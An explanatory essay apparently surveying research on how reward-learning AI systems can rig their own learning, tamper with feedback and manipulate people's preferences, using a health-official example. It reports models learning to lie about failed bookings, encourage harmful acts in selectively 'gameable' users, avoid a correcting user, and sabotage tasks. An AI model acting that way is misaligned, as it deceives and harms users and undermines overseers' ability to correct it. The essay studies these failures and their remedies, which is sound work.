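
score(h) = sum over all R of P(R | h) × R(h)

The AI's actions affect this formula in two ways, because h determines both how well the AI does according to each R and how much each R counts. The AI can therefore raise its score either by doing a better job or by acting so that an R that is easier to satisfy counts more.

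A process is unriggable if the second method doesn't work on average. Let e(h) be the expected reward function after history h, which is the average of the candidates weighted by P(R | h). The process is unriggable if, from any point in the history onwards,

sum over all complete h of P(h | policy) × e(h)

is the same for every policy. The AI can still choose how much to find out, but it can't expect its choices to push the answer in a particular direction. Ordinary evidence follows the same rule: someone who expects an experiment to make them more confident in a theory should be more confident already.

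P(h | policy) depends on what the AI believes about its environment, so the same process can be unriggable for an AI that knows little and riggable for one that knows more.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose the official wants B and her deputy wants A. The adviser has two candidate reward functions, R_A for delivering A and R_B for delivering B, and it adopts whichever one matches the first answer it gets. Since A is easier to deliver, R_A pays 10 and R_B pays 1. (These are the figures from Armstrong and colleagues' own example, in which a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor.)

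If the adviser knows what each of them would say, it will ask the deputy. The process is riggable because the expected reward function is R_A if the adviser asks him and R_B if it asks her.

Now suppose the deputy works in another city and the trip costs 1, whichever reward function applies.

| Whom the adviser asks | Value by R_A | Value by R_B | Reward function it adopts | Its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
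| The official | 10 | 1 | R_B | 1 |
| The deputy | 9 | 0 | R_A | 9 |

The adviser makes the trip even though asking the official is better according to both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that every possible result of the AI's policy is worse than every possible result of some other policy, according to every candidate reward function.

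An AI with an unriggable learning process provably never chooses a policy when another is certain to do better by every candidate reward function. The better policy also does better by any mixture of the candidates. Because an unriggable process gives the same expected mixture whatever the AI does, the better policy gets the higher score.

A riggable process doesn't always lead to a sacrifice. When the trip had no cost, the adviser gained by asking the deputy, but asking him was no worse than asking the official by either reward function. The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the AI sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another in a way that preserves mixtures, such as by subtracting the cost of the trip from both candidates. So a developer who sees no sacrifice in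 testing may only have tested reward functions for which rigging is harmless.

### A fair coin that the adviser can reverse

An unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose the official and her deputy are the only two applicants for a grant, and a fair coin decides which one the adviser helps. On heads, the adviser writes the deputy's application and adopts R_A, which now gives a reward of 1 if A wins the grant. On tails, the adviser writes the official's application and adopts R_B, which now gives a reward of 1 if B wins.

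Before the toss, the adviser can press a button that swaps the two rewards but not the applications. Either way, it has an even chance of ending up with R_A or R_B, so the process is unriggable. But if its best application would win 60% of the time and a deliberately terrible one would lose 95% of the time, pressing the button raises its expected score from 0.6 to 0.95. It then sabotages whichever official it is supposed to help. (In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the AI plays chess and arranges to get its reward for losing.)

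In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggests a comparison with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment whose average effect is zero, even though it may help some patients and harm others. A process that meets the stronger condition is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient. The adviser's button changes the reward function on every toss, but its average effect is zero.

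### An answer sealed beforehand

A process meets the stronger condition, uninfluenceable, if it only uncovers a fact about the environment. Formally, there must be some fixed rule that gives a probability P(R | μ) to each reward function in each possible environment μ, such that for every history

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The AI's actions can affect how much it learns about the environment μ, but not which reward function goes with μ. The coin example doesn't meet this condition because, in an environment where the coin lands heads, P(R_A | μ) would have to be 1 when the adviser leaves the button alone and 0 when the adviser presses it.

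Suppose instead that the two officials chose a programme last week and sealed their decision in an envelope. The adviser may expect more reward if they chose A, but it can't make that more likely by choosing whom to ask. It also gains nothing by leaving the envelope closed. If it already knows that they chose B, its reward function is R_B whether or not it looks.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an AI can't expect its beliefs about the environment to move in a known direction. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history. The AI makes the same observations with the same probabilities under both processes, and the same policy is best.

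This is less reassuring than it sounds. In the coin example, the extra environments are ones in which pressing the button would also have changed how the coin landed. Suppose that in one of them, the coin lands heads if the adviser leaves the button alone and tails if the adviser presses it. The reward function is then R_A either way, and in the opposite environment it is R_B either way. The process now depends only on the environment, but the adviser still presses the button and writes a terrible application. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the converse may require "impossible" environments.

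*why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a better reason to want the stronger condition. Suppose the adviser doesn't know what either official will say, and thinks "she wants A and he wants B" is as likely as the reverse. The process is unriggable, but only by coincidence. If the adviser finds the deputy's diary, the two probabilities will probably differ, and it can gain by choosing whom to ask. A diary that hints at the contents of the envelope doesn't create this opportunity, because it changes what the adviser expects to hear from both officials by the same amount.

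### What she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers choose a default policy and tell the AI to maximise the reward function that the process would have produced if the AI had followed that policy. In symbols,

P(R | μ) = sum over all h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

If an AI's reward depends on the note that will be in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write that note itself. If the reward depends instead on the note that would have been there had nobody turned the AI on, the AI can still write a note, but its note is no evidence of what the other note would have contained.

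They tested this in a small grid with the child's career choice. Money lay on one side of the starting square and a stethoscope on the other. The banker reward function gave 10 for the money, the doctor one gave 1 for the stethoscope, and each turn subtracted 0.1. The father was one square away and the mother two. The standard AI treated the two reward functions as equally likely until it had asked one of the parents. The counterfactual AI's default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward.

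| What the parents would say | What the standard AI learned to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual AI's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
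| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the AI already knows what the mother will say, but it has to hear her say it before the banker reward counts in full. The second row is more worrying because the AI knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids asking them so that it keeps the half-weight on the banker reward. An adviser that expected the official to choose B could likewise avoid calling her.

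### The price of the repair

The counterfactual AI does well in the grid because the developers chose a good default policy. Suppose the adviser's default is never to contact the official. She would then have read the short briefing and approved A, so the adviser would deliver A and leave her 3 worse off than with B. The repair removes the adviser's influence on her answer, including the useful part. A default policy of sending her the full briefing would produce the right answer, but then someone other than the adviser has to decide what a full briefing contains. (Whether a no-action baseline can define manipulation is a separate question.)

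The adviser also has to predict a conversation that never takes place. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it can learn to do so only if people's feedback works in the same stable way in the real and imagined cases. The prediction can take a lot of computation. This method may also lead the adviser to ignore a genuine correction. If the official changes her mind because of hospital statistics she would never have seen under the default policy, the adviser will disregard the change.

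Unriggability also conflicts with human control. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so developers have to settle a great deal in advance. For example, they have to define "the official" and "asking" precisely enough for a machine. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

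They also give an algebraic method for making a process unriggable. After each action, the method adds a correction to the reward function to cancel the change that the action was expected to cause in it. But the result can be a reward function that nobody proposed, such as 1.5 × R_A − 0.5 × R_B, which penalises success at B.

### Tampering with feedback

Everitt and colleagues study a closely related problem, feedback tampering, in which an AI influences how people train or update its reward function. In their example, an AI is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards it for bringing rocks instead. If the AI passes its user, the user corrects the reward function. The AI can also walk around the user or step on tiles that change the rewards directly, and what it does depends on its design.

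| What the AI maximises | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Whatever reward it receives | Makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| Its current reward function, allowing for the effect of future changes on its behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Its current reward function, planning as if it would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds |
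| The user's true reward function, which it treats as a hidden fact | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| The reward function the user would have given it under a default policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The last two designs are uninfluenceable. The first of them depends heavily on the developers' assumptions about how people's wishes produce their feedback. The usual Boltzmann formula, for example, doesn't describe feedback that the AI has tampered with. If the assumptions are wrong, the AI may dismiss a real correction as uninformative.

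Both designs also give the AI a reason to find out what the user wants. This is mostly desirable, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an AI that can't steer the answer might still go to unreasonable lengths to learn it, such as forcefully interrogating someone.

The design in the third row neither resists correction nor prepares for it. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining it with uninfluenceable learning. The AI would then plan for what it might learn about the user's wishes, but ignore the possibility of people replacing the learning process. If that process went wrong, the AI would have no reason to stop people from replacing it.

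Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study an AI that can influence every source of feedback. In their method, people approve or disapprove of an action chosen separately from the one the AI takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback doesn't automatically earn the approval that results. This removes the incentive to tamper for what the researchers call a natural class of corruptions. The method also worked in complex 3D environments.

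*The Veto Variable* (2026) applies the earlier results to people's power to override an AI. If the people who enforce a goal stand between an agent and that goal, the agent has an incentive to change how they enforce it. The paper draws on the same remedies, including judging future outcomes by the current reward function and using counterfactual feedback.

### A fixed answer can be the wrong one

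None of these conditions ensures that the fixed reward function is good. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an AI whose reward function always measures how much its human teacher smiles. The AI can't rig this function because it never changes, but it can get more reward by giving the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, an adviser always rewarded for the official's approval has an uninfluenceable reward function but still has an incentive to leave out the side effect.

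A careful method of learning a preference can be riggable even when a careless one is not. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to learn whether people prefer cake or death and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it learns a real fact about what that guard says, but the guard may be the liar. It could instead work out which guard is truthful first, and commit to an answer only when it is certain. This second method sounds better, but it is riggable because, if death is easier to provide, the AI can stop just short of certainty or force the truthful guard to say "death".

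### What could be in the envelope

Uninfluenceable learning requires a fact that the AI can't affect, which Armstrong's early post *uninfluenceable agents* describes as an outside fact about the universe. For the official, the obvious candidate is the weight she gives the side effect before the adviser contacts her. But if she has never thought about such side effects, that weight may not exist yet, just as Armstrong's ranking of the Star Wars films didn't exist until he worked it out.

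Suppose she would settle on −5 and choose B if the conversation began with patients' experiences, but would settle on −1 and choose A if it began with the number of lives saved. Both conversations are truthful. An adviser that learns her preference from her final answer can therefore steer that answer by choosing which topic to raise first.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, warns of a slower version of this, which it calls "preference laundering". A system that adapts to one person over a long period might shift that person's preferences towards its own ends, and then appear to serve those preferences.

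A better candidate for the envelope is how she would respond to each possible conversation. That is a fact about her now, so nothing the adviser says later can change it. But her responses include both a weight of −5 and a weight of −1, so the developers still need a rule for turning them into one reward function. They could pick a standard conversation, which is the counterfactual repair again. They could also average the weights. With these two conversations the average is −3, which makes A worth 0, and B wins. Adding two more conversations that end at −1 raises the average to −2, and the programmes are tied.

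Such a rule is a normative assumption, and her brain can't supply it. The adviser can't rig the result once the developers have chosen the rule, but the developers can, by deciding which conversations to include. The rule may also overrule the official herself. If the real conversation left her at −1 and the rule said −3, the adviser would deliver B to someone who now wanted A. (Preferences that really do change over time make this harder still.)

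## Preferences that change, and whose preferences count

A correct record of what someone wants can go out of date. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant could know exactly what Alice wanted at both times and still not know which request to obey. It may also have helped cause the change. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction could learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well.

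### A reward function that the AI can change

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person might be in. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. When the world is in state s, the person is in state θ and the AI takes action a, the next pair of states has the probability

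T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so an action can change the person as well as the world. The state θ covers anything that affects the person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. A person in one state can also judge what happens to them in another.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them would turn him into a believer who rates it at +100. No policy is best under both his original and his changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous.

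Developers who want to train a system for Bob must therefore choose an objective, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one. The objective scores each whole course of events, and so settles whose judgement counts at each step. Once they have chosen it, they can turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a single reward function by including Bob's history in the description of the world.

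### The official's two selves

Suppose the health official now knows all the facts about both programmes. She funds one programme a year for three years, and the adviser chooses which one. During the first year, the adviser can hold conversations with her that would change the weight she gives the side effect from −5 to −1 from the second year onwards. A's worth to her would then rise from −2 to 2, while B's would stay at 1. Without the adviser, she would keep the weight at −5 and fund B.

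The table applies the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, assuming that the adviser holds the conversations only if they raise its score.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Conversations? | Programmes | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Each year, her self of that year | Yes | B, A, A | 5 |
| Final reward | Her self at the end, for all three years | Yes | A, A, A | 6 |
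| Initial reward | Her self at the start, for all three years | No | B, B, B | 3 |
| Natural shifts | Each year, the self she would have been without the adviser | No | B, B, B | 3 |
| Constrained real-time | Her self of that year, but the adviser may not alter how she changes | No | B, B, B | 3 |
| Myopic | Her present self, for the present year only | No | B, B, B | 1 each year |
| Privileged reward | A self that the developers choose | No | B if they choose −5, A if they choose −1 | 3 or 6 |
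| ParetoUD | Both selves, neither of which may do worse than without the adviser | No | B, B, B | 3 by either self |

Under real-time reward, the adviser can earn more by changing the official's values, because she is easier to please if she minds the side effect less. This is true even though she judges each year by the values she holds at the time, which may sound like the fairest rule. The final-reward adviser goes further and delivers A in the first year, which she rates at −2 at the time but approves of by the end.

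How far ahead the adviser plans also matters. Suppose the conversations are unpleasant and lower her reward by 3 in the first year. Under real-time reward, they then raise the adviser's score only if it plans at least five years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and one irreversible change. If the changed person's average reward can exceed anything the original person could get, an adviser that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

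Planning only for the short term doesn't solve the problem, because some ways of influencing users increase reward immediately. Misleading headlines get clicks right away but later make readers distrust the recommendations, and a system that plans only for the short term doesn't take that later distrust into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

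They also argue that common training methods resemble these objectives, though the comparison is somewhat simplified. Recommender systems that maximise engagement over time resemble real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because annotators judge a reply after it has affected them. A developer who learns a user's reward function once and then trains a system to plan by it uses something like initial reward.

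### What goes wrong with the cautious objectives

Most of the objectives recommend B for the official, but they do badly in other cases. The initial reward objective can lock people into the preferences they start with. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developers learn his reward function, the best policy under this objective is to keep showing them to him, and to win him back if he loses interest. Relearning his reward function every year may not help, because he'll ask for more of the same each time.

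Optimizing initial reward can also push people away from their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he isn't pursuing it. An AI could motivate him to, but once he was a poet, he would hate it and rate his life at −10 per step. An AI optimizing initial reward, natural shifts or myopic reward would still make him a poet and keep him one.

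Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (the "UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable") stop the AI from influencing Derek, but they also stop it from influencing nearly everyone else. Consider again the official who has never heard of the side effect. Without the adviser she would fund A, which looks worth 3 to her. Since θ includes beliefs, telling her about the side effect would change θ, so constrained real-time reward forbids it. ParetoUD doesn't allow a switch to B either, because by her uninformed standards B is worth only 1. Under both objectives she ends up with A, which is really worth −2.

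Carroll and colleagues think it is reasonable not to count a change in belief as a change in the reward function. The adviser could then tell her, but only if the developers can separate her beliefs from her preferences, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be very difficult in practice.

ParetoUD also depends on what would happen without the adviser. Suppose the informed official would otherwise have funded nothing. Two years of B and one of A would then be acceptable. Her original self scores this plan 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is no worse than funding nothing, and her changed self scores it 4. Both selves score three years of B at 3. Neither plan is better by both selves' scores, so the objective allows either.

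### Two stories with the same numbers

A defender of real-time reward might say that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, his original self would rate it much lower than −100, and the system would then leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues reply that this is strategic voting. If the original Bob can lower his rating to get the result he wants, the believing Bob can raise his own, and this would continue without end. The defender's argument also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which many philosophers and economists would dispute.

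A second example has the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. But exercise would give her energy, and then she would want the nudges, even for the times when she is tired. Many people who think the system should leave Bob alone would think the trainer should nudge Diana, although some would call that paternalistic. An objective that uses only the numbers must treat both cases alike, so if those people are right, it gets one case wrong.

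The official's numbers also don't show why she changed. Her weight might move from −5 to −1 because the adviser wore her down, or because she thought carefully about what patients can bear and decided she had been too cautious. Each objective in the table gives the same result in both cases. Choosing whether her earlier or later self has authority therefore requires a normative assumption about how she changed.

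Carroll and colleagues reach this conclusion even though they assume that developers know all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. Real developers would also have to learn both. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of which self's preferences should count.

### Training on users' approval

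An AI can learn to influence people without an explicit model of how they change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on approval from users simulated by other language models. They mainly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who rated some conversations thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers then trained it on these ratings.

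| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the harms, which made users more likely to try it |
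| A user asks a political question that reveals their views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that they could approve of harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and gave harmful replies only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

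Even such a small group matters, because a model can get more reward by treating it differently. Suppose 98% of users like good advice, 2% like encouragement, and every user gives 1 for the kind of reply they like and −1 for the other kind. A model that gives everyone good advice gets an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everyone gets −0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the replies it likes gets 1. Personalising replies is the only way to get the last 0.04, and the reward doesn't distinguish this personalising from the kind that benefits users.

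Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of this filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political tasks, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

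Standard tests would have missed much of this. The trained models' scores for flattery and toxicity were often about the same as before training, and any difference disappeared when only 2% of users were gameable. The extra safety training improved the scores in some cases without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful. When the researchers let a trained model reason in private before replying, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

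The researchers found similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards. They did not test real users, and they admit that the feedback in the smoking task was unrealistic. Most of the model's tactics exploited weaknesses that users already had. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to show whether a model would learn to change someone's values gradually, as the official's adviser does.

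### What happens to people who use AI

More recent studies test whether using AI changes what real people want. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect held whichever partner people had originally wanted.

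Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who talked to a human and then moved towards humans, rather than from people who talked to an AI and moved towards AI. The group sizes implied by the paper's statistical tests suggest that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had already chosen AI before the chat. Those who talked to an AI also came to think it more supportive than they had expected, so some of them may simply have learned something about AI.

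In a longer study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. Preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that people felt closer to a chatbot and told it more about themselves over successive sessions, though the study can't establish whether one caused the other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found the effect described in its title over three weeks.

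These studies show that preferences can change while people use AI, but not whether a developer's training rewarded the change. Developers may not be tracking such changes. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models don't represent changing preferences.

### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) accepts that AI systems will inevitably shape people's preferences and proposes limits on how the systems do so. Its model separates a person's beliefs from their preferences and divides the preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. The AI tries to maximise an estimate of the person's well-being over a whole course of events, but it may use only policies that meet five constraints.

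Kanwal and Tran call these constraints meta-preferences and propose them as general limits for everyone, so the official might not hold any of them herself. Kanwal and Tran don't claim that their list is the only correct one.

| Constraint | What it requires | Does it stop the adviser's conversations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inner coherence | The total conflict between her layers of preference stays below a limit | Only if they cause enough conflict |
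| Reflective endorsement | Her final self's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit | No, because her final self approves |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy | It depends on the limit and the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences are not expected to grow | No, because she knows the facts |
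| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options | Perhaps, while it is uncertain |

The paper gives formulas for the first four. Bounded influence is the most promising for the official. Its main quantity is

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences under the AI's policy and under the baseline

The gap must never exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps over time must not exceed another. If the baseline is to leave her alone, the conversations create a gap of 4. She comes to prefer A to B only when the weight rises above −2, which requires a gap of more than 3. So if the first limit is below 3, the adviser cannot reverse her preference for B, although it can still weaken it.

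Kanwal and Tran say the first limit restricts how fast preferences may change, but the formula restricts their total distance from the baseline. If the limit is 1 and the weight rises by 0.5 a year, the adviser breaks the limit in the third year, however small each step is. Under the second limit, a single lasting change of 1 adds 1 to the total every year, so it uses up a limit of 10 in ten years even if the adviser does nothing more.

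The baseline matters as much as the limits. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. If the developers compare the adviser with a persuasive human colleague who would have brought the official's weight to −2, a limit of 1 lets the adviser take it to −1, and A wins.

### Moving the limits

An AI can satisfy some of these constraints by changing the person the constraints are meant to protect. Reflective endorsement has this weakness, as final reward does. Suppose the adviser delivers A in the first year, against the official's wishes. If her weight on A stays at −5, she will be dissatisfied at the end, and the adviser may break the constraint. The adviser can avoid this by changing her mind before the final judgement.

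Inner coherence has a similar weakness. Suppose the official's wish for quick results favours A and her concern for patients' safety favours B. The adviser can reduce the conflict by weakening either the wish or the concern. Kanwal and Tran would want the more immediate goal to give way to the deeper commitment, but their suggested measures of disagreement treat both layers the same, so weakening her concern for safety counts as much of an improvement as weakening her wish for quick results.

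The adviser can also get around empowerment under uncertainty by persuading the official firmly. This constraint is strongest while the AI is unsure what she wants, and a firmly persuaded official's preferences are easier to infer than a hesitant one's. Epistemic integrity is harder to get around because it relies on evidence about the facts, but its minimum requirement is weak. If the official already assumes that A has no side effect, an adviser that says nothing about it hasn't made her error worse.

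Bounded influence resists this kind of manipulation better because the adviser can't change its baseline, just as it can't change the default policy in an uninfluenceable learning process. But someone has to set the limits. If the official sets her own, the adviser could first persuade her that openness to influence is a virtue, so that she raises her limit from 2 to 4, and then work on her view of the side effect. Kanwal and Tran include preferences about one's own motives in the identity layer, so the first step would count towards the gap. How much it counted would depend on the distance measure, which the paper doesn't specify, and a small change in her attitude to influence could permit a large change in her other preferences.

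Developers could prevent this by fixing the limits before the adviser meets her. That gives priority to her initial preferences, or to the developers' judgment, and she might later want more help to change than the limits allow. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge a related problem with using "no intervention" as the baseline. That baseline works for preventing manipulation, but not when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, because intervention may then be necessary to preserve their agency. Before choosing a baseline, someone has to decide whether the official's −5 is a value to protect or a fear she would be better off without.

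## Telling explanation from manipulation

Limits on an AI's influence on people restrict good advice along with bad. Developers would rather forbid manipulation and allow explanation, but then they need a definition that separates the two. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong argued that nobody can distinguish them without relying on values.

An AI has a reason to influence people if it needs them to do something, or if its goal includes their state of mind. Even a friendly AI has this reason, because it would want people to be happy rather than miserable.

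A well-meaning AI that wants to tell the health official something important will simplify, leave out details that don't matter and some that arguably do, emphasise whatever helps her understand, and play down whatever would confuse her. A clever manipulator would do the same things. Truthfulness doesn't distinguish them either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep another person off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. Armstrong adds that an AI could manipulate people with the whole truth by choosing the order of the facts.

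The only difference he could find between explanation and manipulation was whether people end up understanding the situation better. That is hard to measure, and rewarding it creates a new problem, because the AI is then rewarded for producing a particular state of mind. People normally judge manipulation by its methods, but this reward depends only on the result.

Armstrong didn't think the problem was hopeless, because developers could ban the most extreme practices and an AI whose values were close to ours would have less reason to use them. Similarly, he argued that designers of "low-impact" AI, which is supposed to do its task while changing little else, need some human values to decide which changes matter. Any action has an enormous impact by the standards of someone who cares only about that action. A reader objected that the same reasoning would prove that no AI can be friendly,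 since there is always some standard by which its actions are terrible. Armstrong replied that defining friendliness also requires human values.

### Teachers, predictions and useful facts

Another reader pointed out that, on this account, a teacher who wants students to understand something is manipulating them. Teachers also seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. He thinks greater understanding tends to make people more individualist and less attached to tradition. He likes those changes, but they are changes in values, and he can see why other people object to them.

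The reader replied that if such changes are side effects, explanation might still have a definition of its own. It could also be safer to specify what an AI may do than to list everything it may not, as computer security researchers have found. This narrowed the disagreement. Armstrong believed he could define explanation, but he wasn't confident that anyone could define "explanation with no manipulation".

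One reader suggested testing people's understanding by what they can predict, but thought this might only deal with false impressions, not with an AI that exploits conflicts within a person. For example, the adviser could keep talking about the official's wish for quick results and never mention her concern for safety. The adviser would then have steered her even if she could predict the effects of both programmes perfectly.

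Better understanding can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose the official overrates two other programmes, D and E. She thinks D is worth 2 and E is worth 1, so she would choose D. That would be the right choice, because they are really worth 2/3 and 1/2. The adviser then gives her accurate evidence about D alone. Her beliefs become more accurate as she lowers her estimate of D to 2/3, but she now switches to E. The reader who devised this kind of example argued that deliberately causing such a switch should count as manipulation.

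The example is also a problem for a proposal to reward an AI for telling people the facts that are most valuable to them, given what they believe and want. The official wouldn't expect evidence about D to hurt her, because she thinks that at worst it will leave her choice unchanged. Only someone who knows that she also overrates E can predict the harm.

### Seven criteria applied to the adviser

These examples count against simple definitions, but they don't prove that every definition must fail. Researchers have proposed several criteria for manipulation, and the table applies them to three things that the adviser might do:

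- It might tell the official about A's side effect, because its reward is the real worth of the programme she picks.
- It might hide the side effect, because its reward is the apparent worth.
- It might tell her everything and then persuade her to lower the side effect's weight from −5 to −1, because its reward is her later satisfaction with A.

Assume that without the adviser she would fund neither programme.

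| Sign of manipulation | Telling her | Hiding the side effect | Changing the weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive: the adviser gains by influencing her | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent: it influences her on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness: she is unaware of the influence | No | Yes | Depends on how open the adviser is |
| Harm: she ends up worse off | No | Yes | Yes by her old values, no by her new ones |
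| Her values end up far from what they would have been without the adviser | No | No | Yes |
| The adviser moves her away from what an idealised self would conclude | No | Yes | Depends on how long that self reflects |
| The adviser cares what she ends up wanting | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Incentive, intent, covertness and harm come from Carroll and colleagues, who describe difficulties with all four.

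An AI has an incentive to influence someone if it can change its own reward by changing that person's beliefs or behaviour. The adviser has this incentive whether it gains from the official's knowledge or her ignorance. A system won't necessarily act on such an incentive, although the models trained on simulated users' approval did. A language model can also copy manipulative behaviour from its training text without gaining anything by it. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a good deal of the manipulation that systems learn, so removing those incentives could help even if they aren't part of the definition of manipulation.

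Requiring intent is meant to exclude accidents, such as a remark a system makes once while trying things at random. One definition that Carroll and colleagues cite requires, roughly, that the AI performed the action, had an alternative, and expected no alternative to do better. The honest adviser meets all three conditions, because it could have hidden the side effect but expected to earn less that way. Applying the definition also requires knowing what an AI expects and wants, which developers can't easily determine for a language model.

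Covertness is a better test. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an attempt to influence them is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation would then require some concealment. But it isn't clear what the person has to know. The official may not know how the adviser chose its facts, how developers trained it, or even that an AI wrote the briefing. Every good summary also leaves out material that its reader never sees. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covertness on average means more manipulation, but warns that relying on this measure sometimes backfires.

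*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead counts an AI as manipulative only if both its objective and its steering are hidden. An adviser that announced "I am rewarded when you approve a programme" but hid the side effect would therefore not count as manipulative.

One definition of harm asks whether the person would have been better off if the AI had not acted. Compared with funding nothing, telling the official about the side effect leaves her better off by 1, and hiding it leaves her worse off by 2. If the adviser changes her weight to −1 and she funds A, the answer again depends on whether her old or new values count. On some views, manipulation may also do good. Carroll and colleagues mention that changing the default answer on organ donor forms greatly increases registrations, partly because people don't make the effort to change it.

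A definition that required incentive, intent, covertness and harm together would correctly classify both telling the official and hiding the side effect. Incentive and intent don't help distinguish the two cases, because both advisers have them. Judging harm requires values, as Armstrong said.

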